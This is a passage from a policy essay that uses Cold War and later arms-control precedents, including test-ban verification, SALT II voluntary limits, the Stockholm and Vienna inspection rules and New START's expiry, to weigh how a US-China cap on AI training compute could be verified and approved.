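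As a partial remedy, the treaty required the two governments to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have let each calibrate its formula for the other's sites, but only when they ratified. The United States was refusing to ratify because it could not measure Soviet yields well enough, and that refusal kept it from getting some of the data it needed to measure them. Reagan's officials reasonably replied that they could not rely on the yields the Soviet Union supplied for its own tests.

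### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments broke the deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure one of its tests. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

The American team used a method called CORRTEX, in which workers lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb before the test. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so scientists can calculate the yield without relying on distant seismic stations. Both countries also recorded the two tests seismically, so they could check their seismic formulas against independently measured yields.

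Negotiators then wrote a new verification protocol, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed on 1 June 1990. For planned tests above 50 kilotons, the other country could take measurements close to the explosion and record it at designated seismic stations on the testing country's territory. It could also send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 that September, and it entered into force on 11 December.

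The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the treaty was never legally binding during any Soviet test. Only the voluntary promise had limited Soviet testing.

An AI agreement could include a similar joint experiment. Each country could carry out a training run of known size while the other's experts tested their monitoring devices and compared the results with the developer's records. Both governments would then know how large the measurement errors were before anyone made an accusation, though the experiment would not rule out undeclared runs.

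### SALT II as a voluntary limit

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. It capped the number of launchers and bombers, with lower caps for the more dangerous types.

| What the ceiling covered | Maximum for each country |
| --- | --- |
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Launchers of missiles with several warheads, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
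| Launchers of missiles with several warheads | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers of such missiles | 820 |

The SALT II treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On 3 January 1980, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, and the Senate never voted on it. Carter still said that the United States would keep to the treaty if the Soviet Union did.

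Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" during his campaign, but kept to most of it as president. In May 1982 he promised not to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, which became known as the "no undercut" policy.

The policy faced its hardest test in 1985, when the new submarine *Alaska* was about to put the United States over the ceiling on launchers for missiles with several warheads. The United States had 1,190 of these launchers, ten below the ceiling, and the *Alaska* would add 24. In June, Reagan decided to dismantle the 16 missile tubes of an older submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, which brought the total to 1,198 with the *Alaska* included.

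The Soviet Union had also taken about a dozen older submarines out of service as missile carriers by the mid-1980s, mainly to stay within the ceilings of the 1972 freeze, which had legally expired in 1977. It dismantled old missile silos as it brought in new mobile missiles.

One of those mobile missiles, the SS-25, caused a serious dispute. SALT II allowed each country to introduce one new type of light land-based missile, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance on the SS-24. It described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the old SS-13. A modernised missile could differ from the original by no more than 5 percent in features such as size and throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can deliver to its target). American officials said the SS-25 differed by more than that, and the Soviet government replied that they had underestimated the SS-13.

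The other main dispute concerned telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to engineers during a test flight. SALT II allowed a country to encrypt these signals unless doing so impeded verification. American officials complained that Soviet encryption did impede it. Soviet officials asked which signals the Americans needed, but the Americans refused to answer because a list would have revealed what their intelligence agencies could intercept. The rule was almost unworkable because proving a breach meant exposing the methods used to detect it.

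On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that SALT limits would no longer determine American forces, citing Soviet violations. On 28 November the United States exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 by one when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles. A week later the Soviet government announced that it would stay within the limits for the time being.

Even so, the policy had lasted almost eleven months longer than the treaty would have, because SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985.

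### New START after February 2026

The same question has returned with New START. Both countries ratified that treaty, unlike the others, but since it expired on 5 February 2026, only voluntary promises could preserve its limits. Those limits included caps on deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, and a cap of 800 on all launchers, deployed or not.

The two governments had already spent three years observing the limits without inspections. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service, and withheld its own twice-yearly data in return. Both countries kept giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The Biden administration also stayed within the limits, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

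Remote monitoring gave fairly good but inexact results in those years. In January 2025 the State Department assessed that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. It was highly confident that there had been no large-scale breach, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

On 22 September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted it. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty.

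Trump's officials objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, or any of China's growing arsenal. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2026) that the United States could have kept the limits for a year while pursuing a deal with China. Podvig's argument is stronger, since a one-year promise would have left the United States free to build up later. Still, the objection about China shows that two rivals may abandon a limit because of what a third country is doing.

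For a few days there seemed to be an informal understanding. According to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the treaty for six months, and a Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussion. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. But when the American official Christopher Yeaw was asked on 17 February about a quiet agreement to observe the limits, he replied, "I know of no such agreement," RFE/RL reported.

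So only one of the two governments has made the promise. It is uncertain whether both are still within the limits. In July Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States was not yet talking about adding warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report on Russian state media. In August two senior Pentagon officials discussed a review of nuclear forces without saying whether the deployed long-range force would grow. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Congress has already paid for reopening missile tubes on submarines and ordered plans for putting more warheads on land-based missiles.

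Reopening the tubes would undo one of the real cuts the United States made while New START was in force. It reduced the usable tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines from 24 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so the navy could restore 56. Bombers would be even cheaper to restore. The Air Force estimated that making some B-52s nuclear-capable again would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators in February that Russia could outpace the United States if both began adding warheads.

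Diplomacy has produced little since. On 20 October, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

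In one small change at Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control.

### Whether the promises changed anything

Supporters of voluntary observance can point to years of restraint during some of the worst periods of the Cold War. Neither superpower had a legal duty to stay within SALT II's ceilings, and each had weapons programmes that could have exceeded them. The limit of ten warheads on the Soviet SS-18 mattered in particular because the missile could have carried more. As long as both sides kept to the limits, American planners did not have to prepare for the largest force the Soviet Union could build.

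The usual objection is that governments promise what they already intend to do, as they mostly did in Cold War agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, President George W. Bush initially planned to reduce American nuclear forces without a treaty, and signed one in 2002 only because Russia insisted.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to look for weapons a government gave up, or activities it stopped, when it would otherwise have exceeded a limit.

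| Case | What governments gave up | Evidence that the limit cost little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold Test Ban, 1976–1990 | Tests above 150 kilotons, but no weapons | Designers could test larger bombs at reduced yield |
| SALT II, 1979–1986 | The *Sam Rayburn*'s 16 tubes, and older Soviet submarines and silos | Most of what they removed was old |
| New START since February 2026 | No known cuts | Both forces were already at or near the limits |

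The *Sam Rayburn* is the best evidence that a voluntary promise had some effect. The 21-year-old submarine still worked, but Reagan had its missile tubes dismantled because the *Alaska* would otherwise have put the United States over a SALT II ceiling. In 1986 he retired two more old submarines, citing military and budgetary reasons. Someone who counted scrapped submarines without knowing the reasons would have attributed all three to SALT II.

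The best evidence for the objection is that the Soviet Union never made the large cut SALT II would have required. It declared 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed the treaty, so it would have had to remove 254 to reach the later ceiling of 2,250. The United States was in a weak position to demand the reduction because it had never ratified the treaty that set the deadline.

Parallel promises therefore seem able to restrain a country slightly and to make it retire old weapons when new ones arrive. None of these cases shows a country giving up a major new programme because of such a promise, and the United States kept its cruise missiles when they conflicted with SALT II.

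The testing limit is harder to judge. Both countries stopped very large tests and never openly resumed them, a real change from the early 1970s. But the limit they had chosen still let them develop new warheads, and neither had much need for more megaton explosions.

### Conditions for observance, and the AI training cap

These cases suggest that governments can observe an unratified treaty when four conditions hold: the limit is countable, compliance can be checked independently, staying within the limit requires little sacrifice, and both sides have made clear promises. Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. The testing limit lasted despite poor measurement because complying required little sacrifice and exceeding the limit modestly gave no great advantage.

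A training cap of 10^24 FLOP, as in the example agreement, looks easy to count. A developer knows roughly how many operations its run used, and the threshold is a single number. But outsiders would have to estimate that number from other evidence, as seismologists had to estimate yield from magnitude:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds spent training

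Since satellites can't distinguish training from serving customers, analysts would have to guess how many of a site's chips were working on one run. If they thought the share was anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, their estimate of the run's compute would vary tenfold before any other error. The dispute over Soviet tests involved a factor of about two and took years to settle.

A low cap is also very easy to exceed quickly. On Scher and colleagues' assumption that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful training operations a second, these sites would need the following times:

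| Size of site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | About 1,000 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Under 3 hours | 58 days |
| 1.5 million H100s | 11 minutes | 4 days |

Real runs would take longer because spreading work over so many chips reduces efficiency. Even so, a large data centre could exceed the example agreement's cap in an afternoon and resume serving customers the same day. A limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run, would be somewhat easier to monitor, but the largest sites could still exceed it within days.

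The bigger problem with the low cap is how much states would have to give up. It would stop all frontier training from the day the promises took effect, a sacrifice closer to scrapping the 254 weapons the Soviet Union kept than to giving up one submarine, as the United States did. Capping runs at the present maximum would require little sacrifice at first. The sacrifice would grow as developers became ready for larger runs, and one of those runs might soon exceed the cap, as the 131st bomber exceeded the treaty's limit.

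The United States and China would need more than matching public statements to establish reciprocity on AI. In 1976 the American and Soviet governments carried out their own nuclear tests, so a leader who promised to stay below 150 kilotons could order it. A president's statement would not bind private AI companies, so the United States would need either new powers over them or firm commitments from each of them before China could take an American promise seriously. China would have just as much trouble proving to the United States that its own developers were complying.

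The promises should also be specific. Each government could state the limit, how it counts a run, and how much notice it would give before exceeding the limit. Reagan's 1986 announcement gave the Soviet Union six months' warning before the breach. A notice period would matter more for AI than it did for bombers, because an AI developer could exceed a cap on the day its government withdrew the promise.

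Declarations of data centres would suit parallel observance better than the cap. Each government could send the other a list of its large sites every 90 days, and the recipient could check the list against satellite images. A large site left off the list would be fairly easy to notice. Neither country would have to stop training anything. If one stopped sending its list, the other could withhold its own, as the United States did with its nuclear data in 2023.

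## Political commitments and inspection without a treaty

Governments can admit foreign inspectors without ratifying a treaty. In September 1986, 35 countries adopted a document in Stockholm that let each of them inspect the others' military exercises at short notice. Because the document was a political commitment, no parliament had to approve it. American inspectors observed a Soviet exercise near Minsk eleven months later.

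Existing political commitments on AI are much weaker. Most are unclear about what a government or company has to do, and none gives outsiders a right to check compliance. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not say which incidents would count.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975 dealt mainly with borders, trade and human rights. Its 35 signatories, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made clear that it was not a treaty by stating that it could not be registered with the United Nations as one.

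It also contained a short section on military exercises, which can hide preparations for an attack. States would voluntarily announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The Soviet Union was only expected to announce those within 250 kilometres of its European borders. Governments could invite foreign observers, but nobody had a right to inspect.

These rules were weak. In 1981 the Soviet Union held Zapad-81, a military exercise with about 100,000 troops, and left basic details out of its announcement. The United States called this a violation of a political commitment but could do little except complain.

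Talks on stronger rules opened in Stockholm in January 1984. The main obstacle was that the Soviet government had long treated inspection as spying. In August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm and accepted inspection. The delegates finished the text in September, and it took effect on 1 January 1987.

A country that doubted what another was doing could request an inspection of a particular area. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. A team of up to four then had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground, from the air or both. The host could not refuse the inspection, though it could keep the team out of sensitive sites. It did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

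The United States made the first inspection from 28 to 30 August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The exercise involved about 16,000 troops, enough that the Soviet Union had to announce it, but the rules required inviting observers only at 17,000 or more. The inspection let the United States see an exercise it would otherwise have missed. In October, Soviet inspectors visited a NATO exercise in Turkey.

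The INF Treaty, with much more intrusive inspections, followed that December. The Stockholm document probably made those inspections easier to accept, but Mikhail Gorbachev's wider change of policy helped to produce both agreements.

### The Vienna Documents

The same group of countries replaced the Stockholm rules with the Vienna Document of 1990, which added a yearly exchange of data on forces, weapons and budgets, and short "evaluation visits" to check the data at military bases. The group grew as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, and it adopted new versions in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011.

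| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 1992 | Vienna 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exercises states must announce | Over 25,000 troops (voluntary) | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | From 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | Optional | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
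| Inspections a state must accept each year | None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluation visits a state must accept each year | None | None | 1 for every 60 units, up to 15 | 1 for every 60 units, up to 15 |

Governments could revise the Vienna Document quickly because nobody had to ratify the changes. The 1999 version and the adapted CFE Treaty both came out of the Istanbul summit that November. The Vienna Document took effect six weeks later, while the adapted treaty never entered into force. This ease of revision may be the most useful feature of a political commitment for an AI agreement, because its compute thresholds would need regular changes.

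However, political commitments can still be revised only as fast as states agree. Every participating state had to consent to a new version of the document, and after 2014 Russia blocked Western proposals to modernise it.

### How the European rules failed

Two gaps in the rules became serious. First, a government did not have to announce an exercise in advance if it gave its own troops no warning. Russia made heavy use of such "snap" exercises, including one with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as it was seizing Crimea. Second, observers could be kept out by force. When Ukraine then invited unarmed observers from other countries, armed men stopped them from entering the peninsula.

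A government could also report one large exercise as several small ones. Russia and Belarus said that Zapad-2017 involved 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 that would have required observers. Some NATO governments thought the real number was several times higher.

The quota of three inspections a year was also very low for a country the size of Russia, and other states often used it up early, leaving no inspections for a crisis later in the year.

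The rules failed most seriously before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2022 Russia refused a Latvian request to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, citing the pandemic. In February Russia and Belarus held an exercise in Belarus that both governments said was too small to require advance notice. NATO estimated that about 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus.

Ukraine and the Baltic states used a clause that lets a country demand an explanation within 48 hours of any unusual military activity by another. Belarus replied, but without enough detail to satisfy them. Russia neither answered Ukraine nor attended the meeting that followed. On 24 February Russian forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus.

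The Vienna Document was meant to make a surprise attack harder to prepare, but it could not have stopped an army that had orders to invade. Russia's refusals added to the warning signs, but American and British intelligence agencies had already publicly reported the build-up, so other governments learned little new from them.

The document has no expiry date and remains formally in effect. Russia has largely stopped taking part in the data exchange and inspections, while most other members still carry them out. Belarus invited foreign observers to Zapad-2025 in September 2025, and American officers attended.

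### The 1991 nuclear initiatives

Political commitments can also produce deep cuts in weapons without inspection. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, around 2,150 warheads, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The United States had completed its withdrawals by July.

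No treaty in the earlier sections moved nearly as fast, but the circumstances were exceptional. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments wanted thousands of small, portable weapons back under central control. Bush was also giving up weapons the United States no longer had much use for.

This approach was fast, but it left uncertainty about what Russia had done. The governments exchanged no detailed data, and outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its promises, but they had no inspection rights to check.

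Unverified promises are less suitable for AI than they were for old artillery shells. A government gained little by secretly keeping some shells, but one that secretly continued a large training run could end up with the most capable model in the world.

### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

The 2013 freeze on Iran's nuclear programme led to a fuller deal in July 2015 between Iran and the governments that had negotiated the freeze. The State Department told Congress that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it.

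Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and its low-enriched uranium from around 10,000 kilograms to no more than 300. According to American estimates, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

The IAEA checked all this with cameras, seals and daily access to the main enrichment site. Iran also provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and access to undeclared places. If Iran objected to a visit to a suspicious site, a dispute procedure had to settle the matter within 24 days.

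On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that important restrictions would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within its main limits for about another year, then exceeded the uranium limit in July 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

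This case is limited evidence for inspection without a treaty, because the IAEA already had inspectors in Iran under a binding safeguards agreement, which Iran had accepted as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political deal let those inspectors see more. The agency also had trained staff and decades of experience. AI has no inspectorate or safeguards agreement to build on, so the Stockholm document is the better precedent.

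### What governments and companies have promised on AI

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration after a summit in the United Kingdom. The declaration warned that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and it promised cooperation on research into the risks. It set no limits and created no inspection rights. On these points it was weaker even than Helsinki, which at least specified how large a military exercise had to be before states would announce it.

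At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

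American companies had made an earlier set of promises to the White House. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to all 16 companies' public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. Companies scored worst on model weight security, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

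These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so they may understate what companies did. A developer could protect its weights well and still score zero because it had not described its security. But outsiders can't tell that developer from one that did nothing. The 53 percent is therefore mainly a reason to verify compliance, and doesn't prove that companies broke about half their promises.

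| Commitment | Who made it | Measurable limit | Outside inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockholm document, 1986 | 35 countries | Notice of exercises from 13,000 troops | Up to 3 a year, no refusal |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | None |
| White House commitments, 2023–2024 | 16 companies | Few | None as of right |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Each company chooses its own | None as of right |
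| US-China dialogue and channel, 2026 | 2 countries | None announced | None announced |

### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments first discussed AI in this format during trade talks in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two countries to reach a shared understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. He expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen about two months later, according to Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

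Trump and Xi then endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. They set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, schedule the next exchange for November and create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House version is almost identical, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by" November.

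The channel is sensible, but it lacks the details that made the Stockholm rules usable. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each government would tell the other. Nearly two months later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's worry, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

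Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

It is uncertain whether the dialogue met in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue. It reports only that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders' conversation may have been the promised exchange, or officials may have met without announcing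 it.

The most concrete result is a promise about military AI. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account does not include this promise. The promise would go further than a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "major" and "involved" are vague, and a satellite can't show whether an officer or a computer chose a target.

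BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. I would give this report little weight because the official Chinese account lists no such guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reported that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit on the same day that the United States opposed global AI regulation.

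Nothing in these announcements would limit a training run or let either country check the other's data centres. Informal political commitments can include such duties, as Stockholm's did, but the two governments have not agreed on the substance. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent wants American developers to keep their lead as a defence against what he calls "dangerous" Chinese models.

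Some progress is still possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. The Helsinki process also started small, though it took eleven years to progress to inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether a treaty would hold better

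Critics of political commitments say that a government can drop them whenever it likes. The Iran nuclear deal is their best example. In March 2015, four months before negotiators finished it, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

Defenders reply that governments can leave ratified treaties too. The United States gave six months' notice and left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Defenders also doubt that a treaty with Iran was possible. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in a Senate where a majority opposed the deal, so the realistic alternative was no deal.

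In Europe, many countries had both a treaty and a political commitment covering the same kinds of forces, so the two can be compared unusually directly. Russia stopped carrying out the ratified CFE Treaty in December 2007, although the treaty had no clause allowing a suspension, and withdrew from it altogether in 2023. It continued to accept inspections under the Vienna Document, the political commitment, for more than a decade after 2007.

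The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the CFE Treaty limited how many tanks a country could own and, for Russia, where it could put them, while the Vienna Document mostly required countries to share information. Russia may have kept the political commitment longer simply because it was less restrictive.

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, examined why conventional arms control agreements between adversaries succeed. He scored 19 agreements or groups of agreements since 1918 on nine features, including monitoring, on-site inspection and the independence of the body in charge. He rated nine as successes, six as partial successes and four as failures. The failures include the London naval treaties of the 1930s, so a formal treaty did not guarantee success.

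The total score was only weakly related to success, but the involvement of third countries was strongly related to it. Eight of the nine agreements in which third countries had a role succeeded, compared with one of the ten in which they had none. Agreements involving international organisations also tended to do better.

These results are suggestive at most, because nineteen cases is a small sample and many of the successful ones settled a local conflict in which outside powers were much stronger than the parties. No outside power has that advantage over the United States and China. The Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine involved outside states, monitoring and inspection, and still failed completely. Even so, the US-China dialogue has no third party, and a respected outside body could at least receive incident reports and keep a record that neither government controlled.

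I think the critics are right about notice but mostly wrong about durability, because a government that wants to leave will usually find a way out of either kind of agreement. Under a treaty, though, it normally has to wait, and a six-month wait would give the other country time to respond before a banned training run could lawfully begin. A political commitment can also include a notice period, but a government that ignored it would not be breaking international law.

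### A Stockholm document for AI

The United States and China could apply the Stockholm method to the example agreement. Each would announce training runs above a chosen size 42 days in advance, send the other a list of its large data centres and accept short-notice inspections. The agreement could take effect within weeks, and the two governments could update the threshold every year without legislative ratification.

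The time limits would let inspectors see large runs in progress, but not small ones. A run as large as the biggest known one would occupy a large data centre for days or weeks, so it could still be under way when inspectors arrived 36 hours after a request. A run at the example agreement's cap could finish the same afternoon, before inspectors arrived, and they would have to rely on computer logs.

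Negotiators could also close the gaps that Russia used. Developers might split a run into several parts, each below the threshold, as Russia and Belarus allegedly did with their exercises. The rules should therefore add together all the training that goes into one model. They should also cover runs that a company starts with little planning.

A quota of three inspections would be too small for countries with hundreds of large data centres. Tying the number to the number of sites, as the Vienna Document does for evaluation visits, would be better. At one visit for every 60 sites, a country that declared 600 sites would have to accept ten visits a year. Some of these should be reserved for the second half of the year, so that one government can't use up the other's quota in January.

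Stockholm's exception for sensitive sites would be the hardest part to copy. An army could close a command post and still let inspectors count tanks in a field, but in a data centre the machines inspectors need to see are often the sensitive ones. The text would have to specify what companies must show, such as chip serial numbers, power use and job records, and what they may hide, such as model weights and customers' data.

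Private ownership is a bigger obstacle. The governments at Stockholm could open their military exercises to inspection because they commanded the troops, but an American president would need AI companies' consent or new legal powers to open their sites. Companies could consent in writing, perhaps as a condition of federal contracts. China would probably insist on seeing the largest American sites before it opened its own, so the president would need agreement from the companies that own those sites before offering inspections.

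## Domestic approval routes and their speed

How quickly a government approves an agreement depends partly on its domestic procedure. An American president can make some agreements binding on the day of signature, while others need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. But the quickest procedures cover only commitments the president already has the power to carry out, and no existing law clearly lets a president stop a private company from training an AI model.

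A training cap would therefore need a new American law as well as an approved agreement. Both houses of Congress would have to pass that law anyway, so the quickest way to meet both requirements is probably a single bill that approves the agreement and gives the government power over developers.

### The four American routes

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do. In the United States, a treaty is an agreement that goes to the Senate, and other binding agreements are called executive agreements (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

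| Route | Who must agree | Binding internationally? | Example, with time from signature to approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, then the president | Yes | New START, 2010: eight and a half months |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, and the president | Yes | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972: four months |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, 1972: same day |
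| Political commitment | The president | No | Freeze with Iran, 2013: no approval needed |

The first two routes require similar numbers of Senate votes. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. A bill needs only a majority to pass, but its opponents can usually keep the debate going until 60 senators vote to end it. The difference can still decide the outcome. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate by 61 to 38 in November 1993, which was enough for a law but five votes short of two-thirds.

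Lawyers have argued since the 1940s about whether presidents can freely choose between these two routes. Most now think presidents largely can, though a minority believe the Constitution reserves major agreements for the Senate. In the 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a senator that the executive could modify a treaty only through another treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which advises the executive branch, concluded that Congress can authorise the president to change an arms control treaty substantially without the Senate's separate consent. This would be useful for an AI treaty whose thresholds needed updating.

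A sole executive agreement is the fastest way to create a binding duty. On 25 May 1972, American and Soviet officials signed the agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for their warships to avoid collisions, and it entered into force that day. President Nixon could promise this alone because he commanded the navy. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) explains that a president may use this route only for obligations he can carry out under his own constitutional authority. A channel for reporting AI incidents would qualify, and so might limits on the armed forces' use of AI, but a cap on private training runs almost certainly would not.

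Political commitments, which create no legal duty, have become common. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) describes them as increasingly overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements.

### The 1972 joint resolution

President Nixon used two approval routes for the arms agreements he signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. He sent the ABM Treaty on missile defences to the Senate as a treaty, and the five-year freeze on missile launchers to both houses of Congress. They approved the freeze by joint resolution, a form of legislation that the president signs like a bill.

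*92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*, in Voteview's academic database of congressional votes, records the first House vote. Other entries cover the Senate amendment and the final House vote.

| Date in 1972 | Step | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 August | Senate approves the ABM Treaty | 88–2 |
| 18 August | House approves the freeze | 330–7 |
| 14 September | Senate adopts Senator Jackson's amendment | 56–35 |
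| 14 September | Senate approves the freeze | 88–2 |
| 25 September | House accepts the Senate's version | 308–4 |
| 30 September | Nixon signs the joint resolution | |

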